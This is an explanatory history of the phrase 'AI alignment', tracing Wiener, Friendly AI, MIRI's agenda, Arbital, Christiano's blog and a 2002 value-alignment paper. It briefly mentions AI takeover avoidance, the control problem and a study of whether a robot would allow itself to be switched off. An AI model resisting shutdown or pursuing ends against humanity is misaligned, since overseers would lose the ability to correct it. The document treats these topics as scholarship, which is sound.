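# Early uses of the phrase "AI alignment" before 2016, and whether any came before Yudkowsky's

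## The phrase, its relatives and what counts as a first use

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave in accordance with human intentions or values, and the research field that works on it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives roughly this wording as the common understanding, then argues that the whole endeavour is misguided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, defines alignment in its glossary as "creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that other authors use definitions not equivalent to this one.

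In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals that researchers now pursue under the name "AI alignment". Under "task reliability", an aligned system competently does what people ask of it. Under "social judiciousness", it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", a very capable system does not pursue ends that would set it against humanity. A measure can serve one ideal and hurt another. For example, training a chatbot to make fewer things up makes it more reliable, but someone who fears a takeover may object that it also makes the system more capable. Of the three, Jha and colleagues connect takeover avoidance with the phrase's early history. It belongs to what Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls AI existential safety, the effort to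 keep AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction.

Accounts of where the phrase came from involve a few people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute first aimed to build safe advanced AI, but later turned to studying the dangers of such a system, and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought worries about machines far cleverer than people to a wide audience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the leading textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. Paul Christiano is a younger researcher who, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research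 Center in 2021.

### Four things that origin stories run together

Jha and colleagues give two dates for the phrase in the same paper. In the main text, they trace the earliest uses of "the term" to a group of works that begins in 2014. In a footnote, they write that the noun phrase "AI alignment" first appears around 2016. The dates need not conflict, since talk of aligning an AI may be older than the noun phrase. But citing only one of them gives a different history, and much of the disagreement about who was first similarly comes from people dating different things.

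The oldest of these relatives is the idea without the word "alignment", as in this invented example: "Before we switch the machine on, let us check that the goal we gave it is the one we meant." The usual citation is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener adapted from a December 1959 lecture. Wiener starts with machines that learn. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and as a machine learns, its designer loses sight of how it reaches its conclusions. Because such machines also act faster than people can follow, a correction may come too late, so the goal has to be right before the machine starts. Wiener warns that "the purpose put into the machine" must be what its makers truly want, not just something that resembles it.

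In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles that cannot be sold. In another, a machine learns to wage nuclear war from a war game whose rules do not match what the country wants, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival. The article therefore covers much of the later subject, including the fear of disaster, and Großmann reasonably traces the modern concern back "at least" to 1960. But Wiener never uses "align" or "alignment" in it. Related worries also appeared before 1960. Wiener was answering people who scoffed at Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century predictions of machine rule, and Jha and colleagues find similar concerns in Alan Turing in 1951. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant could not establish who had named the problem and offered Wiener's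 conception of it instead.

Writers also use "aligned" as a verb or adjective, as in "A household robot should be aligned with the wishes of the family it serves." *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) reproduces a 2014 sentence in which Russell wrote that a helpful autonomous system must "align its values with those of the humans in its environment". Writing such a sentence doesn't require coining a term, since people already speak of aligning departments with strategies, or aligning wheels. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points to a 1976 paper in which the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote of alignment between people's conduct and their culture's expectations. The blogger thinks AI researchers now use the word in exactly this sense. That may be a little strong, because Stokes and Hewitt were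 interested in how people patch things up after a breach, for instance by apologies and excuses, while AI researchers mostly want to prevent the breach. Still, the parallel shows how easily two writers could arrive at "aligned with human values" without reading each other, so an early example is poor evidence that the later field took its name from it.

The longer phrase "value alignment" is closer to a name because it turns the action into a topic, as in "Our group studies value alignment between robots and their owners." It was in print by 2002, in a conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter that the commenter davidad brought up in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another LessWrong discussion. Some writers use "value alignment" and "AI alignment" interchangeably, but Yudkowsky did not. In *AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) describes the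 "value alignment problem" as the main subproblem, matching an AI's preferences to human preferences, while "AI alignment" covers everything involved in building advanced machines whose operation turns out well. On that definition, research into how fast an AI might gain in ability is part of AI alignment theory, although it does not concern values.

The last form is the compound, the exact noun phrase "AI alignment", which can be a passing phrase or the name of a field. The meaning of the passing phrase depends on the words around it, as in "Better AI alignment with hospital procedure would save the nurses some work." The field name can stand by itself, as in "She left physics to work on AI alignment." Here the writer expects the reader to know what the AI is supposed to be aligned with, or at least to know that there is a body of work with that name. By 2025 this use needed no explanation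 among specialists. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces a call for papers from AAAI-26, a large AI conference, for a "special track on AI Alignment" that covered topics from interpretability to government regulation.

The line between a passing phrase and the name of a field is not sharp. A writer may use "AI alignment" once, define it on the spot, and never return to it. A fair test is whether the phrase could be the title of a talk or course with no "with" after it. If it could, the writer is naming a problem, but if the sentence needs the rest of the clause to make sense, the writer is describing something. The phrase must also refer to what an AI system does or pursues. This excludes software that uses AI to align DNA sequences, which a search for "AI alignment" will also return.

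All of this applies only to an attestation, meaning a datable text that contains the wording. A memory of hearing the phrase in conversation may well be accurate, but it cannot establish the exact words.

### Friendly AI, the control problem and the wish for another name

People were working on the problem well before they called it "alignment". From 2001, Yudkowsky called it "Friendly AI", a term that meant both an AI that benefits humans without harming them and the study of how to build one. In the design Burden describes, the AI's main goal was to become more friendly, and it would revise its notion of friendliness based on experience. Yudkowsky later proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes agreed.

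In ordinary English, a "friendly" machine has pleasant manners, but an AI with perfect manners might still be a disaster. A Language Log reader recalled, in a comment the blog reprinted, that this gap between the technical and plain meanings confused people, and that Yudkowsky switched to "aligned" and "unaligned" for that reason. This is one reader's impression, and the reader did not know whether the switch was Yudkowsky's own idea.

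In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the name "the control problem" for the problem of how to keep a superintelligent system from harming the interests of the people who make it. The name covers more than the system's goals, because people could control a system either by giving it the right aims or by limiting what it can do, for example by shutting it off from the outside world. A machine with terrible aims that was completely contained would be under control, but few people would call it aligned.

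On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky objects to the tone of "control problem" and "AI safety". He compares building an AI to building a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction. "Control problem" can sound as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and its makers had to wrestle with it. "AI safety", by contrast, makes the problem sound like an optional extra. Yudkowsky notes that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what it is to build a bridge. He does not object to "Friendly AI", which he only lists among the other names for the same research problem.

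There was probably also a social reason. Burden dates a new era in the field to shortly after the publication of *Superintelligence*, when talent and money began to arrive. "Friendly AI" was one small institute's term and was tied to that institute's theories, so newcomers from university departments had some reason to prefer a plainer term. According to a participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI's own drafts replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in the autumn of 2014.

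The older names stayed in use for a time, along with a few others. Yudkowsky's answer to the website Edge's annual question for 2015 is titled *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). Christiano still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem in 2016 and used it as the title of a blog, which davidad says was renamed "AI Alignment" some time in the next two years. The absence of "alignment" from a text of 2014 or 2015 is therefore weak evidence about what its author was working on.

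### Which of Yudkowsky's uses?

Whether anyone used the phrase before Yudkowsky depends on which of Yudkowsky's uses we compare against. The Language Log post shows the problem with leaving this undecided. The reader's comment credited the AI sense of the word to Yudkowsky "or at least someone in his circles", and the blogger agreed that this was "certainly true", citing a 2016 essay. That essay is the transcript of Yudkowsky (2016), *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk given at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. If we compare against the talk, MIRI's 2014 papers and even Yudkowsky's own Arbital page count as earlier uses, which is not what anyone asking the question has in mind.

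There are at least four candidates, and each calls for its own test.

| What "Yudkowsky's usage" might mean | Date to beat | What would count as earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's own first "aligned", about an AI and human aims | Unknown without a search of everything Yudkowsky wrote from 2000 on | Another writer's "align" or "aligned" in the same sense |
| The MIRI papers of 2014 that Yudkowsky co-wrote or oversaw | Autumn 2014 | "Aligned" or "alignment" as a settled term for the problem, from someone outside MIRI |
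| The Arbital pages | 26 March 2015, if the wording is that old | The compound as a field name, from another writer |
| The Stanford talk | 5 May 2016 | The compound as a field name, from another writer |

Yudkowsky's earliest use of "aligned" is the hardest of these to date, and whether it came first matters least. The word is ordinary English, so someone with no connection to him might well have used it earlier, but that would do almost nothing to explain how the research field got its name.

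The participants in the 2020 discussion name *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* as the first MIRI paper to use the term, and Jha and colleagues cite a 2014 work by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both MIRI researchers, among the earliest uses. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, led its thinking for years, but calling the term his credits him with his colleagues' wording. The paper's title also uses the verb "aligning" rather than the compound "AI alignment". Someone who wants to show that the compound existed before these 2014 papers would first need to find it in them, or else compare verb forms by looking for an earlier use of "aligned".

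The Arbital page uses the compound as a field name. Yudkowsky created the page on 26 March 2015, but it was last updated on 27 January 2017, so a sentence in the current version could be almost two years younger than the page. The second part of the test is therefore to establish what the page said in 2015. The check matters because a profile on Arbital describes Yudkowsky as cofounder, with Bostrom, of "the field of value alignment theory", which suggests that the site's name for the subject was not always "AI alignment".

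The talk has the most certain date of the four, and it is also the easiest to predate. An earlier use by another writer would only slightly weaken Yudkowsky's claim if that writer got the term from MIRI.

The date of a use doesn't show whether it influenced later ones. According to davidad, almost every contemporary use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI, whoever wrote the words first. That could be true even if the phrase turned up in a text from years before. The earliest use might be a forum comment that nobody answered and that had no influence on later uses.

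## What word counts and web archives can show

People who want to date a phrase often start by counting how often it occurs, which is easier than finding an unanswered forum comment. Language Log's July 2025 post gives such a count for the single word "alignment". The blogger recorded the number of "Google Research results" (presumably Google Scholar) for each five-year period from 1970. Because the collection of papers was also growing, the blogger counted the ordinary word "results" for comparison. The last column shows the count for "results" divided by the count for "alignment", so the ratio falls when "alignment" becomes relatively more common.

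| Years | "alignment" | "results" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 10.53 |
| 1975–1979 | 31,700 | 350,000 | 11.04 |
| 1980–1984 | 56,900 | 355,000 | 6.24 |
| 1985–1989 | 119,999 | 305,000 | 2.54 |
| 1990–1994 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 1.75 |
| 1995–1999 | 363,000 | 546,000 | 1.50 |
| 2000–2004 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 1.24 |
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 0.79 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 0.62 |
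| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 1.05 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 1.86 |

Hits for "alignment" grew about 64-fold between the first period and 2010–2014, while hits for "results" nearly quadrupled. Hits for "alignment" then fell by a fifth while AI researchers were taking up the word.

The broad rise is believable, but the details are probably unreliable. From 2005 to 2014, the search engine reported more papers containing "alignment" than "results", a word that appears in nearly every experimental paper. Search engines estimate totals of this size, and the estimates can be far off, so the fall after 2014 may not reflect any change in how people wrote.

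Even an accurate count of "alignment" could not show when "AI alignment" was first used. If a thousand papers had used the phrase between 2010 and 2014, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the hits for that period. The rest would be about wheels, genes, business strategy and other subjects. The blogger suspects that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* helped to spread the word, and a commenter who works in tech recalled a manager saying "I am totally aligned with you". Both kinds of use add to the total but have nothing to do with AI research.

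*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) has a more relevant count. It covers articles on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, and on the preprint server arXiv, and finds a rise from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. But it counts articles by topic, so it may include some that never use the phrase "AI alignment", and it would probably leave out a 2012 paper that used the phrase once in passing. The forum also opened only in 2018, which must account for some of the growth.

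Google Books can plot how often an exact phrase appears over time, and Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* shows such a plot for that phrase. A plot for "AI alignment" would show roughly when the phrase became common in books, but not when it was first used, because a single occurrence is too small to see on the curve. Finding the first use requires searching for the exact phrase and reading the results.

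### What an exact search brings back

Many of the hits are false. Search engines usually ignore punctuation and capital letters, so a sentence that ends in "AI" followed by one that begins with "Alignment" counts as a match. Some engines also treat "align" and "alignment" as the same word.

The letters "AI" can also stand for Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program. *Adobe Illustrator - Align and Distribute Objects*, a post on a forum for owners of the Glowforge laser cutter, has an attached file called "AI_Align and Distribute" that explains how to line up shapes on a page.

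In other cases "AI" has its usual meaning and "alignment" refers to a technical task. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that the word "alignment" can be confusing outside its context. Its example is bilingual alignment in machine translation, which pairs pieces of a text with their counterparts in another language. Ontology alignment matches the concepts in one structured vocabulary with those in another. Translation and ontologies are old topics in AI, so "AI" and "alignment" appeared near each other in papers long before anyone used them together to name a safety problem.

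Games produce the most misleading matches. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, a character's alignment is its moral outlook. The 1974 edition had lawful, neutral and chaotic alignments, and a second scale from good to evil followed a few years later. A commenter at Language Log remembered that the term came from an earlier wargame, *Chainmail*, where it meant the side a creature would fight for. Computer strategy games adopted the idea, and their players call the computer's side "the AI". In *Alignment Options*, a thread on a *Civilization* forum, someone explains that a human player picks the alignment of a leader named Decius, while a random event picks it for the AI. *Bad girls have all the fun or an analysis of alignment* compares good, neutral and evil play in *Galactic Civilizations*.

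One of these threads, *Broader Alignment*, almost passes the previous section's test, that the phrase must refer to what an AI system does or pursues. In it, a player proposes that a civilization's alignment should change which technologies the AI prefers to research. The proposal concerns a computer program's goals, but it doesn't count because "alignment" here is a label for the side the program plays. An evil AI player that burns down cities is working as its designers intended. For a use to count, the alignment has to be *with* something outside the program, such as its makers' intentions or human interests. A search engine can't check for this, so anyone who finds "AI alignment" in a 2005 gaming forum post has to read the surrounding sentences.

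The name of a website can produce a false match too. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the site opened in a trial version on 10 July 2018 as the "Alignment Forum" and took its present name when it officially launched on 29 October 2018. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Older posts now appear on the new site under the heading "AI Alignment Forum". For example, in *my recent posts*, Christiano announces new articles on "AI control", the older term, and the word "alignment" appears in the site's name but not in his announcement.

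### The Arbital page

Arbital did not show readers when a page was written, and the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, first saved Yudkowsky's page on AI alignment in late 2017. Christiano thought the page was written much later than many other uses of the phrase, including his own, and said so in a forum argument about how broadly people had first used it. When he learned that the page was older, he blamed the missing timestamps and the late archive copy for his mistake, and agreed that Yudkowsky's usage had come first.

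That may have been too large a concession, because the page was created in March 2015 but its wording may have changed later. Christiano's opponent had a screenshot of the broad definition, but it showed an edit from January 2017, and he had found no easy way to see the 2015 version.

Some evidence suggests that the text changed in between. In an outline lower on the page, Yudkowsky lists "interruptibility" as a current research area and as a problem already partly solved for one type of learning system. This fits the paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of papers the institute changed after putting them online, dates the paper's first version to 1 June 2016. The outline is therefore probably at least a year younger than the page.

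The names of the subpages suggest that the title may have changed too. Under the heading "AI alignment", Yudkowsky's page links to a glossary of "Value Alignment Theory", a list of "core VAT subjects" and a test page for the "VAT domain". Other subpages use "AI alignment" in their titles. The simplest explanation is that the collection began as "value alignment theory" and Yudkowsky later renamed some of the pages. If so, the main page might have had a different title in March 2015. But this is a guess based on the page names, and he may have used both terms from the start.

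The site's own records could settle the question. Arbital stored dates but hid them from readers. A saved data file for Alexei Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), the site's page about itself, gives the time he created the page, to the second, and lists many later edits by number, author and time. But it contains the full text of only the 33rd version, from August 2016. A similar file for the alignment page would show when people edited it, but might not show what earlier versions said.

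LessWrong is a better place to look. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) says that LessWrong's team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public content there, and describes an edit history covering both a page's main text and its metadata. If the import preserved old versions, the March 2015 wording should be there. The import also introduced a date that could mislead readers, since LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's page now says "last updated 17th Feb 2025". Until someone produces an older version, the wording is confirmed only from January 2017, eight months after the Stanford talk, so the page can't yet prove that Yudkowsky used the compound in 2015.

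### Christiano's renamed blog

Christiano's posts from 2014 and 2015 now appear on a blog called "AI Alignment", but the blog was called "AI Control" when he wrote them. Reference works can easily pick up the later name. One online bibliography lists Christiano's *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016) as published in "AI Alignment" on 19 November 2016, but the blog probably still had its earlier name then. A participant in the forum argument about Arbital pointed out that nobody had registered the blog's "ai-alignment" web address until 2017.

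In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a page archived before the change, Christiano described the blog as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and gave a Medium address ending in "ai-control". The page was last updated on 2 February 2016, so the old name was still in use then. A longer copy lists Christiano's posts, and none of the first twenty titles contains "alignment". They include "The steering problem", "Scalable AI control" and "Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem".

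The dated copy is now on the AI Alignment Forum, so a search could turn up the words "AI Alignment" beside Christiano's name and the date 2 February 2016, three months before Yudkowsky's talk at Stanford. The forum got its name more than two years after that date, so such a result is not evidence that Christiano used the phrase before Yudkowsky's talk. Only the titles and bodies of Christiano's early posts are evidence of what he called the problem, and even these are best checked against early copies in case he revised them.

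### The retitled MIRI agenda

People tend to make the opposite mistake with the MIRI research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, dating its revision too late. In the 2020 LessWrong discussion, a participant described the current version as a 2017 rewrite and thought the original had disappeared from the internet. Someone from MIRI replied with a link to the original and said they had made the *Revisions* list to help people find old versions.

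MIRI lists three versions of the agenda. The first two, dated 23 December 2014 and 25 June 2015, are called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The third, dated 15 July 2016, is called *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its 2017 date comes from the book that reprinted it in May of that year. MIRI changed the title to avoid confusion with a second agenda, on machine learning. The earlier title already contained the word "aligning".

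MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), which announced the report on the day of its release, quotes the original wording of the report's opening, including the sentence that defines "aligned". The Wayback Machine saved a copy of the report eleven days later, on 3 January 2015, so MIRI's announcement is not the only evidence for the date. This is the only one of the three cases in which both the text and the date are secure.

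A reader can still misquote the agenda. *Revisions* lists it under 2014 with the newer title first, so anyone who copies the entry without the note below it will attach a 2016 title to a 2014 paper. Other papers on the list have a similar problem. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* came out in January 2015, but MIRI edited it in March 2016, so a sentence from the later version is not evidence of how people wrote in 2015. The name of the second agenda also varies, which matters for a history of these words. It is "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" in a note that MIRI added to the announcement in July 2016, but the *Revisions* list drops the word "Value". MIRI also warns that the list is incomplete, so a paper that isn't on it may still have been revised.

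### When a search finds nothing

An early use of a phrase can go unnoticed for decades, even when the phrase is one of the best known in computing. The *Oxford English Dictionary* dated "artificial intelligence" to 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College. In 2022, members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list were discussing a quotation from 1951. Then Shapiro (2026), in *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, reported one from 79 years earlier, in the January 1947 issue of a trade magazine, *Paper Industry and Paper World*. It describes research into artificial intelligence that had led to a machine called "Ace", which could solve mathematical problems in seconds.

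O'Toole (2022), in *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, thought McCarthy should probably keep the credit for naming the field, although someone else had used the phrase first.

Dictionaries are even less help with a newer phrase. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment problem* has only one quotation, from a March 2022 *Forbes* article. According to the entry, Brian Christian's 2020 book made the term popular. Yudkowsky gave a talk called *The AI Alignment Problem* almost six years before the *Forbes* article.

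A dated text proves that a phrase existed by that date, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because searches miss a lot of writing. People delete posts and close websites, and search engines never index some of what remains. Searches also miss private writing, which matters especially here because at least part of the discussion about what to call the field took place by email, including the exchange in which a colleague suggested "AI alignment" to Christiano. An exact search also misses close variants such as "human-machine alignment", which *Large Language Model Alignment* mentions as an alternative name.

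A failed search is better evidence that a phrase was not yet the name of a field than that nobody had used it in passing. Once a group uses a name for its work, the name tends to appear in titles, replies and invitations, some of which usually survive. If "AI alignment" had been the standard name of a research area in 2010, a thorough search of that year's papers and forums ought to find it. But a writer who used the phrase once that year could easily have left no trace that anyone can now find.

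## Scholarly papers before 2014

The earliest known AI paper with "value alignment" in its title is *User-Agent Value Alignment* (2002), by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, which davidad mentioned on LessWrong. The "agent" is software that acts for a person, so the title comes close to "AI alignment" without using that exact phrase.

The paper's date is secure. It appears in AAAI technical report SS-02-07, from the symposium "Safe Learning Agents", which *2002 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* places at Stanford University on 25 to 27 March 2002. The contents list of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* gives some idea of what "safe" meant there, with other papers on an adaptive system for cars called the Driver Advocate, learning in "mission-critical domains" and how monkeys learn. A program that keeps learning after it has been tested may stop behaving as it did in the tests, and the contributors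 disagreed about the remedy. One paper was titled "Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!", while Shapiro and Shachter were willing to let the agent learn as long as what it learned to maximise was good for the user.

### Delegation without trust

Shapiro and Shachter start from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal hands over a task for an agent to carry out. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a homeowner who hires an estate agent. An estate agent on a 3% commission earns only $300 more by holding out for another $10,000, and so may push for a quick sale that the owner would regret.

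This trouble arises only when the agent has private information as well as different interests. LaCroix cites the economists Laffont and Martimort, who point out that if the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly. The homeowner can't write such a contract because she doesn't see how hard the estate agent is trying or what the buyers said. Economists therefore look for incentives that make it in the agent's own interest to do what the principal wants.

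When the agent is a program, a further complication is that the user and the software "lack a common problem frame", in the words of Shapiro and Shachter. A passenger may care about arriving rested, while the car's software registers only speeds and distances. But a designer can write a program's values directly, which no homeowner can do with an estate agent. The remaining problem is mostly one of translation. Shapiro and Gervasio restate the result a year later in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003) and write that "the issue here is communication".

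Shapiro studied both subjects. SERC's profile *Daniel Shapiro* lists a doctorate in management science and engineering from Stanford and a master's degree in AI from MIT.

### What "aligned" meant, and how the proof goes

Shapiro and Shachter use influence diagrams, a standard tool for analysing decisions. Different shapes stand for decisions, uncertain events and utilities, which are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for somebody. Arrows show what affects what. If the user and the agent are in the same diagram, we can trace every way the agent's action affects the user's utility.

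Shapiro and Gervasio distinguish "structural value alignment" from "functional value alignment". An agent has structural alignment if it can affect the user's utility only through features that also count towards its own reward. It has functional alignment, the desired outcome, if it always chooses the action that the user would prefer. They prove that setting the agent's reward correctly can make a structurally aligned agent functionally aligned.

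The argument fits in a line of algebra. Write *a* for the agent's action, *x* for the features that determine its reward, and *U* for the user's utility. Structural alignment means that once we know *x*, learning *a* as well would not change our estimate of *U*. Now set the reward for each *x* equal to the utility that the user expects when *x* occurs, written E[*U* | *x*]. Then, for every action,

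E[reward | *a*] = Σ P(*x* | *a*) × E[*U* | *x*] = E[*U* | *a*]

where the sum runs over all the values of *x*. The middle expression is the average reward, weighted by how likely the action makes each *x*. Because of structural alignment, the same expression is also the user's expected utility from the action. The agent and the user therefore give every action the same score, and whichever action is best for one is best for the other.

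How useful this is depends on how common structural alignment is, and Shapiro and Gervasio report that a designer can always establish it. In the worst case, *x* can include everything the agent does and observes. The action is then part of *x*, so it can affect the user only through *x*.

The drawback is that somebody has to find out the user's expected utility for each possible *x*. In the driving simulator that Shapiro's group used, the car had six basic actions, so ten choices in a row give about 60 million sequences, not counting what the car might see along the way. Designers therefore need good surrogates, a small number of features that the agent can sense and that stand in for what the user cares about. Shapiro and Gervasio were still looking for ways to reduce this work.

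The proof shows that a correct reward always exists and how to construct it, but the construction requires the user's wishes as an input. It also depends on the user's beliefs, so a perfectly aligned car will tailgate if its passenger wrongly thinks that tailgating is harmless.

### An airport example

Suppose that a self-driving car is taking a passenger to the airport. The passenger cares only about catching the flight, which is worth 100, while missing it is worth 0. The car has no way to perceive whether someone caught a flight, but it can record when it arrives, so arrival time is the surrogate. The designer sets the rewards by the recipe:

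| Arrival | Passenger's chance of catching the flight | Passenger's expected utility | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Ten minutes late | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| An hour late | 10% | 10 | 10 |

On the motorway, the car has a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of hitting a jam that makes it an hour late. The back roads always make it ten minutes late. The expected reward is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 for the motorway and 80 for the back roads, so the car takes the back roads, as the passenger would choose to.

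If the designer dislikes lateness and sets the reward for arriving ten minutes late at 60 instead of 80, the back roads score 60 and the motorway still scores 66. The car therefore takes the motorway, and the passenger's chance of catching the flight falls from 80% to 66%. The rewards still rank the three arrivals in the right order, but the gaps between them are wrong. Any reward above 66 for arriving ten minutes late would have led to the right choice.

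A failure of structural alignment is harder to repair. Suppose the car has the correct rewards again, but there is a second back road, just as slow as the first and so winding that it makes the passenger sick, which lowers the passenger's rating by 30. The passenger rates the winding road at 50 and the straight one at 80, but the car scores both at 80. Changing the rewards for arrival times can't fix this, because both roads have the same arrival time. The designer has to give the car something new to sense, such as how sharply it is turning, and include that in the reward.

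### What the work was for

Shapiro wanted people to be able to trust software to do jobs unsupervised. His VideoLectures profile, *Daniel Shapiro*, describes an interest in "establishing trust between artificial agents and their human users". Shapiro and Gervasio call the proof's main consequence the "be all you can be" guarantee: an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent starts to learn.

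They tested the wider approach on a simulated three-lane freeway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. In one experiment, they gave the same driving program four different rewards. The "airport driver" lost reward whenever it left its target speed, the "safe driver" lost reward for getting close to a collision, and the "reckless driver" gained reward for near misses. The "goldfish driver", which carried an imaginary fishbowl, lost reward for every manoeuvre. The four learned clearly different driving styles. The goldfish driver kept the shortest distance to the car ahead, apparently because a car that avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the one in front. Someone who picked that reward to get a gentle ride would also have got tailgating, a small example of the problem the proof addresses.

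The reckless driver could not ram the car in front, because the program applied the emergency brake whatever the reward was. Fixed rules thus protected against the worst outcome, and alignment dealt with the choices the rules left open.

Shapiro and Gervasio also planned a car that would learn from a backseat driver. When the passenger shouted "Slow down!", the car would obey if that was a legal move, then adjust its weights so that slowing down scored higher in similar situations. They predicted that the passenger would correct it less and less often. This was still a plan in 2003, but it would have let the user shape some of the car's preferences during the drive instead of putting a number on everything in advance.

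Neither the abstract of the 2002 paper nor the full text of the 2003 paper mentions human extinction or machines that people can no longer control. The most serious accident mentioned is a car crash. The mathematics sets no upper limit on the agent's capability, so in principle it would cover a superintelligent agent. But the user would then have to assign the right value to every situation the agent could bring about, and Wiener's bottle factory shows how easily people leave one out.

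A method for aligning agents' objective functions with human utility appeared at another AAAI spring symposium in 2004. No later examples from this period turned up. The 2002 paper had 18 citations, or about one a year, when davidad checked in 2020 or later. Later writers on the same subject seem not to have known of it. The history in *Large Language Model Alignment* goes from Wiener in 1960 to Russell in 2014. *Goal Alignment* (2023) is about agents whose specified objective doesn't match the user's true one, which is nearly Shapiro and Shachter's topic, but its review of related work names Wiener and a 2016 paper instead.

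### Did Russell take the phrase from it?

Russell used "value alignment" in a November 2014 essay, and davidad thought it plausible, though not certain, that he did so because of the 2002 paper. No document found so far confirms this.

Russell worked at Berkeley, not far from Stanford, and around 2000 his group was also studying how a program could learn the choices that its programmer had left open. He could well have come across Shapiro's work, though this shows only that borrowing was possible.

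The later papers from Russell's group are more informative because they discuss where the idea comes from. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a robot that tries to satisfy a person's wishes without knowing at first what they are. In a paragraph on economics, the paper notes that value alignment problems "are not intrinsic to artificial agents" and cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article on misplaced rewards and a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on the principal-agent problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), about whether a robot would let a person switch it off, compares the person to a company and the robot to an employee, and cites Kerr again.

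Neither passage cites Shapiro and Shachter, who had applied the principal-agent problem to software 14 years before, though either would have been a natural place to do so. This is weak evidence against the idea that Russell borrowed the phrase from them. Russell had several co-authors, and whoever wrote these paragraphs may not have known where he first met the phrase. People also pick up wording from talks and conversations and forget where they heard it.

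The similarity in meaning is also weak evidence that one group took the phrase from the other. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), a post on a political science blog, reports that people in AI typically answered "the user's values" when the blogger pressed them on what they meant by "value-aligned AI". That was also the meaning in 2002. Anyone who builds software for users is likely to read the words that way, so two groups could have arrived at the phrase separately.

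### Incentives, goals and "aligning actions"

The economic work that Russell's group cited dates from long before 2002. Kerr's article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" is about misaligned incentives, although its title doesn't use the word "misaligned". One of its examples is universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

By 2002, economists could also measure alignment. In slides for a talk on *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell credits the economist George Baker with a 2002 model that compares a performance measure with what is valuable to the principal, in terms of "scale" and "alignment". For example, a shop assistant can put effort into selling or into helping customers. Both are worth the same to the owner, but the assistant's bonus depends on sales alone. On a graph with selling on one axis and helping on the other, the owner's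 interest is an arrow halfway between the axes, and the bonus is an arrow along the selling axis, 45 degrees away. In the simplest version of the model, where the cost of each kind of effort rises with its square, the largest fraction of a perfect measure's value that the owner can get is the squared cosine of that angle, which here is half. A larger bonus changes the scale but not the angle.

This differs from the AI problem in that employees have desires of their own, which a contract can only work around. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in what the principal and the agent know, because if people could write down the correct reward, they could program it in. Shapiro and Shachter had much the same view of software. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) similarly notes that economists usually take the agent's goals as given,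 while AI researchers have to supply them. It adds that the agent's actions are what ultimately matter to the principal. Functional alignment in the 2002 sense already meets that standard, because it concerns the agent's choices.

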